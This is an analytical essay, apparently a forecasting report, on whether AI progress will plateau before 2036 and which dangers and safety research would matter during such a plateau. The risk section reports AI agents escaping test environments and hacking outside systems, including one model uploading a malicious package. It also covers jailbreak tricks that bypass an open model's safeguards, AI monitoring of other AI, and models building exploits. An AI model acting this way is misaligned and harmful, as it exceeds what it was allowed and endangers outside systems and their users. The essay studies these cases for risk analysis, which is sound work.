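Pretraining has therefore not reached a ceiling, but the AI100 panel may still be right about scale. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10^26 operations to train, often far less. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which is where the panel expected progress to come from. He also thinks compute may still be the most important resource, since companies use so much of it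 for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

### Similar loss, very different ability

Capability can also rise when pretraining does not improve. The table compares the losses of some OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 凤凰网 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
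| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. For comparison, the top score among Anthropic's released models rose 9.5 points between June and November 2026. The main difference between GPT-4o and o3 is that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason step by step. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Scores also rose from 130 to 140.5 across three successive Claude Sonnet models, although all three had the same prediction loss of 0.279.

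Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* finds that the first of these jumps, from GPT-4o to o1, took little additional training compute. A new method can therefore raise capability even when inputs barely grow.

Ord doubts that this can go on for long. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses OpenAI's benchmark data to estimate that a gain which takes 100 times more compute when a model runs takes 10,000 times more in reinforcement learning. Companies could make such increases at first because they had used so little compute for reinforcement learning before. If reinforcement learning's share of compute stopped rising, a 10,000-fold increase would take ten years if total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and 35 years if it grew 1.3-fold. Ord's estimate describes particular models and methods, though, and better methods could change the ratio.

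A comparison of open-weight models suggests how much progress would continue if pretraining stopped improving. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that capability still grew about half as fast among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If time horizons behaved the same way, a complete halt in pretraining improvements would lengthen their doubling time from 3.6 months to about seven, the pace METR measured up to early 2025. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models.

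### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

A simple calculation shows how much of a slowdown to expect. Assume that every doubling of compute brings the same number of doublings of the time horizon, and that nothing else contributes. Compute now grows 2.5-fold a year and horizons double every 3.6 months. If compute growth fell to g-fold a year, the new doubling time in months would be

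3.6 × ln 2.5 / ln g

If g is 1.3, that is 3.6 × 0.916 / 0.262, or about 12.6 months. The table starts from METR's horizon of 27 hours and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Yearly growth in compute | Horizon doubles every | Growth over ten years | Horizon after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 8.1 months | 28,000-fold | About 370 working years |
| 1.3-fold | 12.6 months | 750-fold | 10 working years |
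| 1.1-fold | 35 months | 11-fold | 7 to 8 working weeks |
| None | Never | None | 27 hours |

At 1.3-fold growth, compute would grow more slowly than efficiency gains alone might allow, and horizons would still grow about 750-fold. Slower growth in inputs alone would therefore slow progress in software but not stop it. A plateau would require compute growth to stay close to zero for most of the decade. The top rows are far beyond anything METR can measure, so they indicate only that the rule leaves plenty of room for progress.

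Several of the assumptions could be wrong, and the errors wouldn't all push the forecast in the same direction. The rule attributes all progress to compute, so it probably overstates the slowdown. If half of the growth in horizons came from algorithms that needed no extra compute, the doubling time at 1.3-fold growth would be 5.6 months instead of 12.6. The rule also fits the recent past badly. When growth in chip sales fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold, horizons should have started doubling about half as fast, but they doubled faster. Chips take time to come into use, which may explain part of this. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

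Other assumptions make the slowdown look too mild. Each doubling of compute might yield less as the easy gains run out. If each one produced half as many doublings of the horizon as it does now, and compute grew 1.3-fold a year, horizons would grow only 27-fold in ten years, to between four and five months of work. The calculation also treats growth in chip sales as growth in the compute available for research, but companies may have to use more of their chips to serve paying customers. Even a horizon of ten working years in software would be compatible with the plateau forecast if the skill didn't carry over to other jobs.

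Published models of slower compute growth make some of the same choices. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that time horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so slower compute growth holds back both. The model rules out a runaway loop driven by software alone, so anyone who expects one will find it too pessimistic. But its link between compute and algorithms is plausible because, as Davidson points out, many algorithms help only in large training runs.

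The forum post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* considers a company that suddenly has a tenth of the compute. Its model treats AI development as one continuous training run, so each new algorithm also improves the results of compute spent years earlier. A real company would have to train again with the new algorithm, at a tenth of its former speed. The post acknowledges that it therefore underestimates the slowdown. The table above has the same problem, because a sudden cut would slow progress more than a gradual decline to the same growth rate.

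### What an investment crash would add

A financial crash could cause such a cut. It could start even while models were still improving, if investors lost patience or interest rates rose. Companies that had signed contracts on the scale of Anthropic's would then owe payments they had expected to cover with future sales. If they broke the contracts, the firms that had borrowed to build data centers for them would lose the income they needed to repay their loans.

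Research would probably suffer more than existing products. A company short of cash would move chips from experiments to paying customers, cut staff and postpone large training runs. Progress in algorithms, the half of overall progress that might have continued through an ordinary slowdown, would then slow along with compute. Recovery would also take time, because cancelling a chip factory in 2028 would reduce the supply of chips in 2032 or 2033, even if investors had returned by then.

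But the chips that companies have already bought would still work after a crash. After the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, other firms bought fibre-optic cable cheaply from bankrupt owners and used it. Universities and surviving AI companies could do the same with data centers, though only for a few years, because AI chips become obsolete much faster than cable.

Under the rule used in the table, three years with no growth in compute followed by seven years of 1.3-fold annual growth would still multiply time horizons about a hundredfold, to well over a year of full-time work. A crash could cause a plateau lasting until 2036 only if investors stayed away for most of the decade, or if researchers stopped finding better methods before funding returned.

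## How likely a ten-year plateau is

A ten-year plateau requires progress to stall before AI can take over most skilled jobs, and then to stay stalled for ten years. A forecaster can estimate the two chances separately and multiply them.

A stall could end because researchers find a better method or because funding and chip supply recover. If its chance of ending is the same every year, q, it lasts at least ten years with probability (1 − q)^10. The last three columns show this probability multiplied by three possible values for the chance that a stall begins.

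| Yearly chance of ending | Chance of lasting ten years | Total if a stall is 20% likely | Total if 40% likely | Total if 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| 10% | 35% | 7% | 14% | 21% |
| 20% | 11% | 2% | 4% | 6% |

If a stall has a 20% chance of ending each year, even someone certain that AI is about to stall should give a ten-year plateau only an 11% chance. Sceptics usually argue that present methods will stop producing progress, which bears only on whether a stall begins, not how long it lasts.

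Uncertainty about q, the yearly chance that a stall ends, makes a long plateau more likely than the average value of q suggests. A forecaster who thinks 5% and 20% are equally likely should calculate the chance of a ten-year stall at each rate, 60% and 11%, and average the results, which gives about 35%. Using the average rate of 12.5% gives only 26%. If a stall had already lasted five years, that would be evidence for the lower rate, and the forecaster should then be about 70% confident that q is 5%.

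### What would end a stall sooner

Sood and colleagues found a median wait of about 4.5 years between improvements, which corresponds to a yearly chance of an improvement of roughly 20%. But their count includes small improvements, which would not end a plateau in AI.

The yearly chance that a stall ends should also depend on research effort. Suppose present effort gives a stall a 15% chance of ending each year, and each unit of effort is equally likely to produce the breakthrough. With m times the effort, a stall lasts ten years with probability 0.85^(10m). That is 20% at today's effort, 44% if effort halves and 4% if it doubles. An investment crash that drastically cut research would therefore help prolong a plateau as well as start one. Extra researchers would shorten a stall by less than the formula implies if they all tried the same few ideas.

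New ideas also tend to get harder to find. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades, but a company with AI systems capable of doing research could start 18 times as many copies within hours by moving chips from other work. The paper therefore treats the rising difficulty of research as perhaps only a minor obstacle, unless AI progress stops before AI systems become useful research assistants. They are already useful assistants in software, so a stall that began now would leave researchers with much better tools than they had in earlier AI winters.

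Those tools would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient software cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. The cause of the plateau might also stall gains in software efficiency, but hardware alone, improving 1.5-fold a year, would still cut the cost by a factor of 58 over the decade.

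Running many copies of an AI researcher might be little use against some obstacles, however. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the paper, proposes that AI trained on human writing faces an "abstraction barrier", meaning that it can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. The paper suggests that a model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If the missing method for general AI needs a new concept of that kind, a million automated researchers could search for ten years without finding it.

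### Where a stall is most likely

Genewein and colleagues also judge, with low confidence, that AI is more likely to plateau before AGI, or to pass smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence, than to stall at about human level. One reason they give is that if individual systems stopped improving at human level while compute kept growing, companies could run millions of them together, and the group might achieve things that no single system could.

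This supports the idea that a plateau, if it comes, will come early. But the paper defines AGI as roughly median human ability across a broad set of cognitive tasks, and the median person can't do most skilled jobs without training. A system that stalled at that level and couldn't learn on the job would count as AGI in the paper and still fit the plateau forecast.

### What forecasters were asked

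Most published forecasts are about when AGI will arrive, and few are about whether progress will stall. Lifland and colleagues gave the fastest recent forecast in the AI Futures Project's November update. Their co-author Brendan Halstead had given a longer-range forecast in the project's August update. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post from November 2025, gives the same panel's earlier answers. Sarma and colleagues summarize prediction markets and the large survey of AI researchers.

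| Forecasters | Asked in | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues (six authors) | Nov 2026 | Will AI that can automate all white-collar work arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development? | 35% to 65% |
| Halstead | Aug 2026 | By January 2035, would a leading AI company rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools, if progress is as fast as technically feasible? | 80% |
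| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr to May 2026 | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when? | 80%; median year 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr to May 2026 | The same | 80%; median year 2047 |
| Prediction markets | Early 2026 | When will AGI arrive? (definitions vary) | 2030s |
| AI researchers | 2023 | When will machines outperform people at every task? | 2047 |
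| *Introducing LEAP*, experts | 2025 | What share of the panel will say at the end of 2030 that "slow progress" fits best? | 28% |

The experts on the panel put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 if it comes this century at all. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives about 20%, which seems to favour a plateau. But the Forecasting Research Institute set a very high bar for AGI. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI that could do 60% of skilled jobs would end the plateau years before it met that standard. The panel also answered in the spring, before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

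Halstead put the chance that programming will be fully automated by 2035 at 80%. His model had given nearly 90%, which he thought too confident. If AI couldn't take over programming, it probably couldn't take over most other skilled work either, so the remaining 20% is close to the lowest probability he could have given the plateau forecast in August. He and his colleagues have since come to expect faster progress. Their forecasts exclude political intervention, and a pause that stopped development could keep the plateau forecast true for as long as the pause lasted.

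The 28% for "slow progress" comes closest to a direct forecast of a plateau, since in that scenario AI is a useful assistant without transformative effects. *Introducing LEAP* presented the figure as the probability of that scenario. Readers objected because the panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each description. Someone sure that progress will be moderate could still expect 28% of the panel to call it slow.

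Sarma and colleagues note that different framings of the same definition can move the median forecast in such surveys by 10 to 15 years. Better questions would name an observable event, such as AI passing a trial across a broad sample of skilled jobs by December 2036. Forecasters could separately estimate the probability that METR's time horizon, measured on a fixed set of tasks, fails to double over some two-year period. The first question would test the ceiling on AI's abilities, and the second would test whether progress below that ceiling had stalled.

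### How past forecasts turned out

People who claimed that AI progress had stalled have a poor record so far. In late 2024 they cited disappointing pretraining runs, just before reasoning models raised scores sharply. They made the claim again in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many users, although METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks models can complete, had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 185 days in 2024.

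More careful forecasters also became too pessimistic. Ryan Greenblatt had expected very fast progress in 2025 and didn't see it. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He still expected horizons to keep doubling about every 170 days, which would bring 80% success on month-long tasks in mid-2029. If they instead double every 3.6 months, METR's current pace, from an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 6.8 hours, AI would get there in the spring or early summer of 2028. It is too early to judge his forecasts for full automation.

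Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 was also too low, but only slightly, based on METR's November figures. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she forecast more than that because growth might have sped up. She raised her forecast in March, and that correction now looks like a larger mistake than the January forecast.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group expected AI to help less with research. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress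 as much as the group now believes it is. Forecasts that move this far in a year are weak evidence about 2036.

In October the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd counts one as apparently solved in September 2026, with an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations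 of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, followed in November.

Most of these misses were in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Todd notes that forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. The record therefore gives good reason to distrust predictions that AI will stop improving at checkable tasks, but much less reason to expect AI to take over most skilled jobs soon.

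Some prominent fast forecasts have failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September and marked four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, expected radiologists to be obsolete by 2021.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
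- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expected agents to join the workforce that year.

The site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about fast forecasts in general. *AI 2027* did much better. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 75% of the predicted speed, a development the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 16 months.

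In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government to expect AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts. That date is near, but public models have reached this level only in parts of mathematics and computer science, if anywhere.

Slow forecasts have missed by more years than fast ones, but the comparison is partly unfair because a prediction for 2054 can come true 28 years early, while a prediction for 2025 can so far be only about a year late. Hinton's prediction is already five years late and still hasn't come true. If AI needs another 20 years to take over most skilled jobs, today's fast forecasts will look much worse.

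### A rough estimate

The evidence supports only rough estimates of how likely a plateau is. A 40% chance that progress stalls before AI can do most skilled jobs seems reasonable. Growth in chips and spending will probably slow, and models still fall short at work that people have to grade. But no current measurement shows a stall, and people who predicted one have repeatedly been wrong. If a plateau does begin, a 15% chance each year that it ends is a fair guess. That is below the historical 20% because only a large improvement would count, and well above 5% because so many people and AI systems would be looking for one.

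Together these give 0.4 × 0.20, or about an 8% chance of a stall that lasts ten full years. The result falls to 3% if a stall has a 25% chance of starting and a 20% chance of ending each year, and rises to 21% if those chances are 60% and 10%.

The plateau forecast itself is easier to satisfy, since it requires only that AI can't take over most skilled jobs by December 2036. If a stall began at the end of 2028 and AI needed another year to reach that level once progress resumed, a seven-year stall would be enough. A stall that long has a 32% chance at the same yearly rate, or 13% after multiplying by 40%. Progress could also be steady but too slow to reach that level by 2036, which might add another 10 percentage points. Together, these give the forecast a little under a one in four chance of coming true.

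The next year could change that estimate substantially. If AI can replace the researchers at a leading company during 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, a stall will have little time to begin before AI can do most other skilled work. If 2027 passes without this happening, their forecast will have been wrong, but a delay of a year or two would be much shorter than a ten-year plateau.

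## Which dangers and safety research would matter most during a plateau

A plateau would postpone the dangers of AI that is better than people at everything, but it would not make AI safe. Systems on sale in December 2026 can already break into computer networks and answer questions about dangerous viruses. If progress stopped, people would have years to find harmful uses for systems at least that capable.

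### Dangers that present systems already pose

Cyberattacks are the best-measured danger. On December 1 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. Both models took over the whole network in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A well-guarded company would be harder to attack, but many hospitals and town halls lack good defences.

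Biological attacks are much rarer than cyberattacks, because an attacker needs more than knowledge: materials, equipment and a way to spread the pathogen without getting caught. The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory) that biological weapons depend more on knowledge than chemical or nuclear ones do, since many people could obtain the materials. AI could supply some of the missing knowledge. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Neither test shows that a novice could make a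 weapon with the answers.

AI agents have also attacked systems that nobody asked them to attack. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions cases from the summer in which agents from several developers escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. Anthropic examined four of its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

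Barak calls this kind of failure "bounded misalignment". The model does its task badly or by unacceptable means, but it doesn't secretly pursue some unrelated goal. If he is right, developers can use one AI system to watch another, because the two won't conspire. A plateau would give developers years to improve this monitoring while the models' faults stayed much the same. Barak accepts that more capable models might start to scheme.

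Rare failures would still add up as use grew. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Agents could become that common without becoming more capable. If each did one task a day and one task in a million ended in a break-in, there would be nearly 2,000 break-ins a day.

AI could also help a few people control many others. A government that wants to persecute its opponents needs officials to do the work, and officials sometimes leak, refuse or resign. Barak worries that AI systems would do none of these. He also points out that courts and legislatures have adopted AI more slowly than the executive branch they are supposed to check. A plateau would not remove this danger, because present systems can read and sort millions of messages. The danger also complicates the response to other risks,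 since reserving the best models for governments and trusted companies would hinder criminals but give those organizations more power. Barak would restrict models only to address specific, measurable risks, and would give journalists, courts and ordinary citizens capable AI of their own.

### How a frozen frontier spreads

While AI keeps improving, a company that restricts access to its best model always has capabilities that outsiders lack. In a plateau, competitors would soon catch up because the best models would no longer be improving.

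The best open-weight models are already close to the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the October gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

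Test results differ on whether the gap is larger overall or in cybersecurity, but either way it is a matter of months. CAISI compared GLM-5.2, released in June, with older American models and found it about six months behind overall but four months behind in cybersecurity.

The developer of a closed model can monitor its customers, ban some of them or withdraw the model. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can remove its safeguards and share copies, and nobody can recall it.

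Claude Mythos Preview is an example of such a delay. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break in) from start to finish without help. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that a Chinese open-weight model had similar abilities. In the paper's simulated tests, simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

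Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with open-weight models, so readers might discount their alarm. But other tests support their view of GLM-5.3's ability. It was also the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

Evidence of harm is harder to find. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by October 6, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Stewart also links to Epoch AI data showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. This evidence counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is less informative about the long run, because criminals need time to adopt new tools and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

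The delay could grow if open-weight developers stopped publishing their best work. Barak imagines China doing so after a serious incident elsewhere. But the models already published by then would be enough for many attacks and would run on cheaper machines every year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in August 2025 that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware in a year or less.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

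Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. If the price of hacking fell at the same rate, AISI's $168 attack would cost about $13 after one year and $1 after two. A criminal group with $10,000 could afford about 60 attempts now and about 10,000 in two years.

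The price of an AI ability falls more slowly as the ability gets older. Roodman and Bye found that it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. After two years of a plateau, few abilities would be new, so the slower rate would be typical.

Prices might fall even more slowly. One reader of their article pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors partly subsidize today's prices. An investment crash would end that subsidy. If software efficiency also stopped improving, attackers would gain only from better hardware, at perhaps 1.5-fold a year.

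| Yearly fall in price | Now | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $168 | $13 | $1 | Under a tenth of a cent |
| 4.7-fold | $168 | $36 | $8 | 7 cents |
| 1.5-fold | $168 | $112 | $75 | $22 |

Even in the bottom row, the price of using a model would deter few criminals. Other obstacles would matter more, since thieves would still have to choose victims, move stolen money and avoid arrest.

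AISI compared what pairs of models cost on hacking tasks that both always solved, and the price gap varied a lot between pairs. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, a 45-fold difference, although the two do about equally well on short tasks and came out only five months apart. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and its closed counterpart $15.17, a 2.5-fold difference. A smooth yearly rate is therefore a rough guide to what any one attack will cost.

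### Using the delay to build defenses

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, opposes trying to stop dangerous models from spreading entirely, though she shares the worry of those who want governments to do so. She argues that a government can follow the most advanced models by watching a small number of huge data centers. But to keep a particular ability from terrorists, it would have to watch smaller and smaller computers as that ability got cheaper.

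She compares this to a world in which each new bomb design needed less uranium. Inspectors could guard the large stockpiles at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner proposes treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer". Once a leading model can do something dangerous, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and have limited time to prepare. Against cyberattacks, they could help power companies and hospitals rework their security, build the new abilities into widely used defensive software, and plan for recovery after a major attack. In biology, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as examples and says she is not an expert in either field.

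Developers can lengthen the delay by holding back open releases for a while, which Toner supports. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps novices with laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise prefer resilience to restricting access. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries, including the United States and the UK, urged organizations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes their warning to mean they no longer think anyone can keep these abilities from attackers.

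Finding flaws protects users only once the fixes reach them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from those fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by loading a malicious web page. So if a defender uses AI to find 10,000 flaws, each published fix gives attackers a hint unless the updates go out quickly.

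A plateau would suit Toner's approach better than rapid progress would. She says she doesn't like our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. In a plateau, the last dangerous abilities to emerge beforehand would spread within months, and the first year or two might be the worst. After that, few new dangerous abilities would appear, so defenders could catch up.

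Suppose each scan by the best available AI finds half of the remaining flaws that such an AI can find in a program. If the owners fix what each scan finds, only about one in a thousand of those flaws will be left after ten scans, and an attacker with the same AI would find very little. Progress is slower in real programs, because the last flaws are usually the hardest to find and every new feature adds more. But during a plateau the defenders' position still improves each year, because they don't have to start again with each new model.

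Barak expects AI to favour defenders in the end, though he thinks attackers may adopt it faster in the short run. Software companies neglect security because new features bring in money, while customers bear much of the cost of a break-in. Cheap AI labour would reduce the need to choose between features and security. It could also give a small clinic its own round-the-clock security staff to install updates and watch for intruders.

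Two problems would remain even after years without progress. Toner warns that somebody may find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and defenders would then have no time to prepare. Biological defenses also take longer to build than software fixes take to install. A government would have to pay for vaccine factories and disease monitoring for years, perhaps without ever seeing an attack.

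### Research for short and long timelines

Safety researchers have to decide whether to prepare for general AI in a few years or in a few decades. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of this choice. It counts AI as coming "soon" if it arrives within 20 years, by 2035, and "later" if it arrives in the 50 years after that. The dividing line falls a year before the plateau test ends.

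His model assumes diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more year of research then does ten times as much good on a problem that will get 100 researcher-years as on one that will get 1,000. The value of a little extra work on the soon problem, as a multiple of its value on the later one, is

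(p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

Here p is the probability of facing each problem, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work people will have done on the problem by the time they need the answer.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues. Their median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario as to the later one, and that the later scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though the early scenario was less likely.

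His second model makes the opposite assumption, that work done today attracts more work later, so adding 1% to all past work on a problem also adds 1% to its future total. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and slightly favours the later problem. He thought the truth lay between the models and concluded only that neither kind of work was vastly better than the other. Estimates of the ratio of total work also ranged from 1.4 to 30.

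The odds have changed since 2015. Here, general AI includes AI that can take over most skilled jobs. If the plateau forecast has a little under a one in four chance of being right, general AI is roughly three times as likely to come soon as later. With the other medians unchanged, the first model gives 3 × 1.5 × 10 = 45, which strongly favours working on the problem of general AI that comes soon.

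The second model can still favor long-term work. Most safety researchers now study language models, so the near-term problem has probably received more work than the later one. If it has received five times as much, the ratio is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Long-term work has become less likely to matter but also more neglected, and it is most valuable when it brings in people who would not otherwise have joined the field.

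Training safety researchers is more valuable if a plateau delays general AI. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 contributes little if general AI arrives in 2029, but may do 20 years of research and teach others if it arrives in 2050. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes a similar point about building a community of safety researchers in China, which would take a long time. By contrast, detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if little time remains.

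Theoretical research into what an AI system's goals are, or how one mind can safely supervise a more capable one, may take decades to produce anything usable, so it also seems to need long timelines. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a badly incomplete research programme could help, because people could hand it to AI systems once these are capable enough to continue the research. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. One critic replied that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but that short timelines still make such work perhaps ten times less useful, because the same people could be studying existing systems.

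This disagreement would matter less in a plateau. People would have time to finish some of the theory themselves, and they would need to, because AI that could take over an unfinished programme would still be years away.

Byrnes expects language models to stop short of general ability, but he is no more relaxed about safety than people who expect them to reach it. He thinks researchers should be working urgently even if they knew that general AI was decades away, because a safety problem that takes 30 years to solve won't be solved in time if the AI arrives in 20.

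### What keeps its value if the method changes

A plateau that ends with a new method could make much safety research obsolete. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (2024), AI policy researcher Anton Leicht points to an earlier change of method, from simple decision-making programs to neural networks. Neural networks are harder to inspect, but they don't seem to pursue a single fixed goal in the crude way that some early safety researchers feared, so that problem became less pressing.

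Byrnes expects the next method to depend much more on reinforcement learning, as he thinks the human brain does. He considers this more dangerous than learning mainly by imitating text, and doubts that ideas developed for language models would apply to it. When a reader asked why unknown algorithms shouldn't turn out easier to control, Byrnes answered that he was comparing language models with systems built around reinforcement learning, not with a complete unknown.

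He first wrote this in 2023, when reinforcement learning was a minor final step in training language models. It has since become a main source of their gains in coding and mathematics. Today's models therefore resemble the systems he worries about more than the 2023 models did, so research on how they learn to cheat on tasks or fool their graders is more likely to apply to those systems.

Interpretability researchers look inside a model to find out how it produces its answers. Their work is probably the safety research most vulnerable to a change in how AI is built, because their tools fit particular designs. They could adapt many of these tools if the next system is still a large neural network, but might keep little more than their experience if it works differently. A plateau would help them in the meantime, because they could study one model for years instead of having to move to a new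 one every few months, as they do now.

Evaluations transfer better because a test of whether a system can break into a network doesn't depend on how the system works. AISI could run its cyber ranges on almost any kind of AI. But the tests need to be hard enough, and during a plateau institutes would be tempted to stop building harder ones, since the old ones would still suit the models on sale. The first system after the plateau might then get full marks on every test. Evaluators could write difficult tests early and keep them in reserve.

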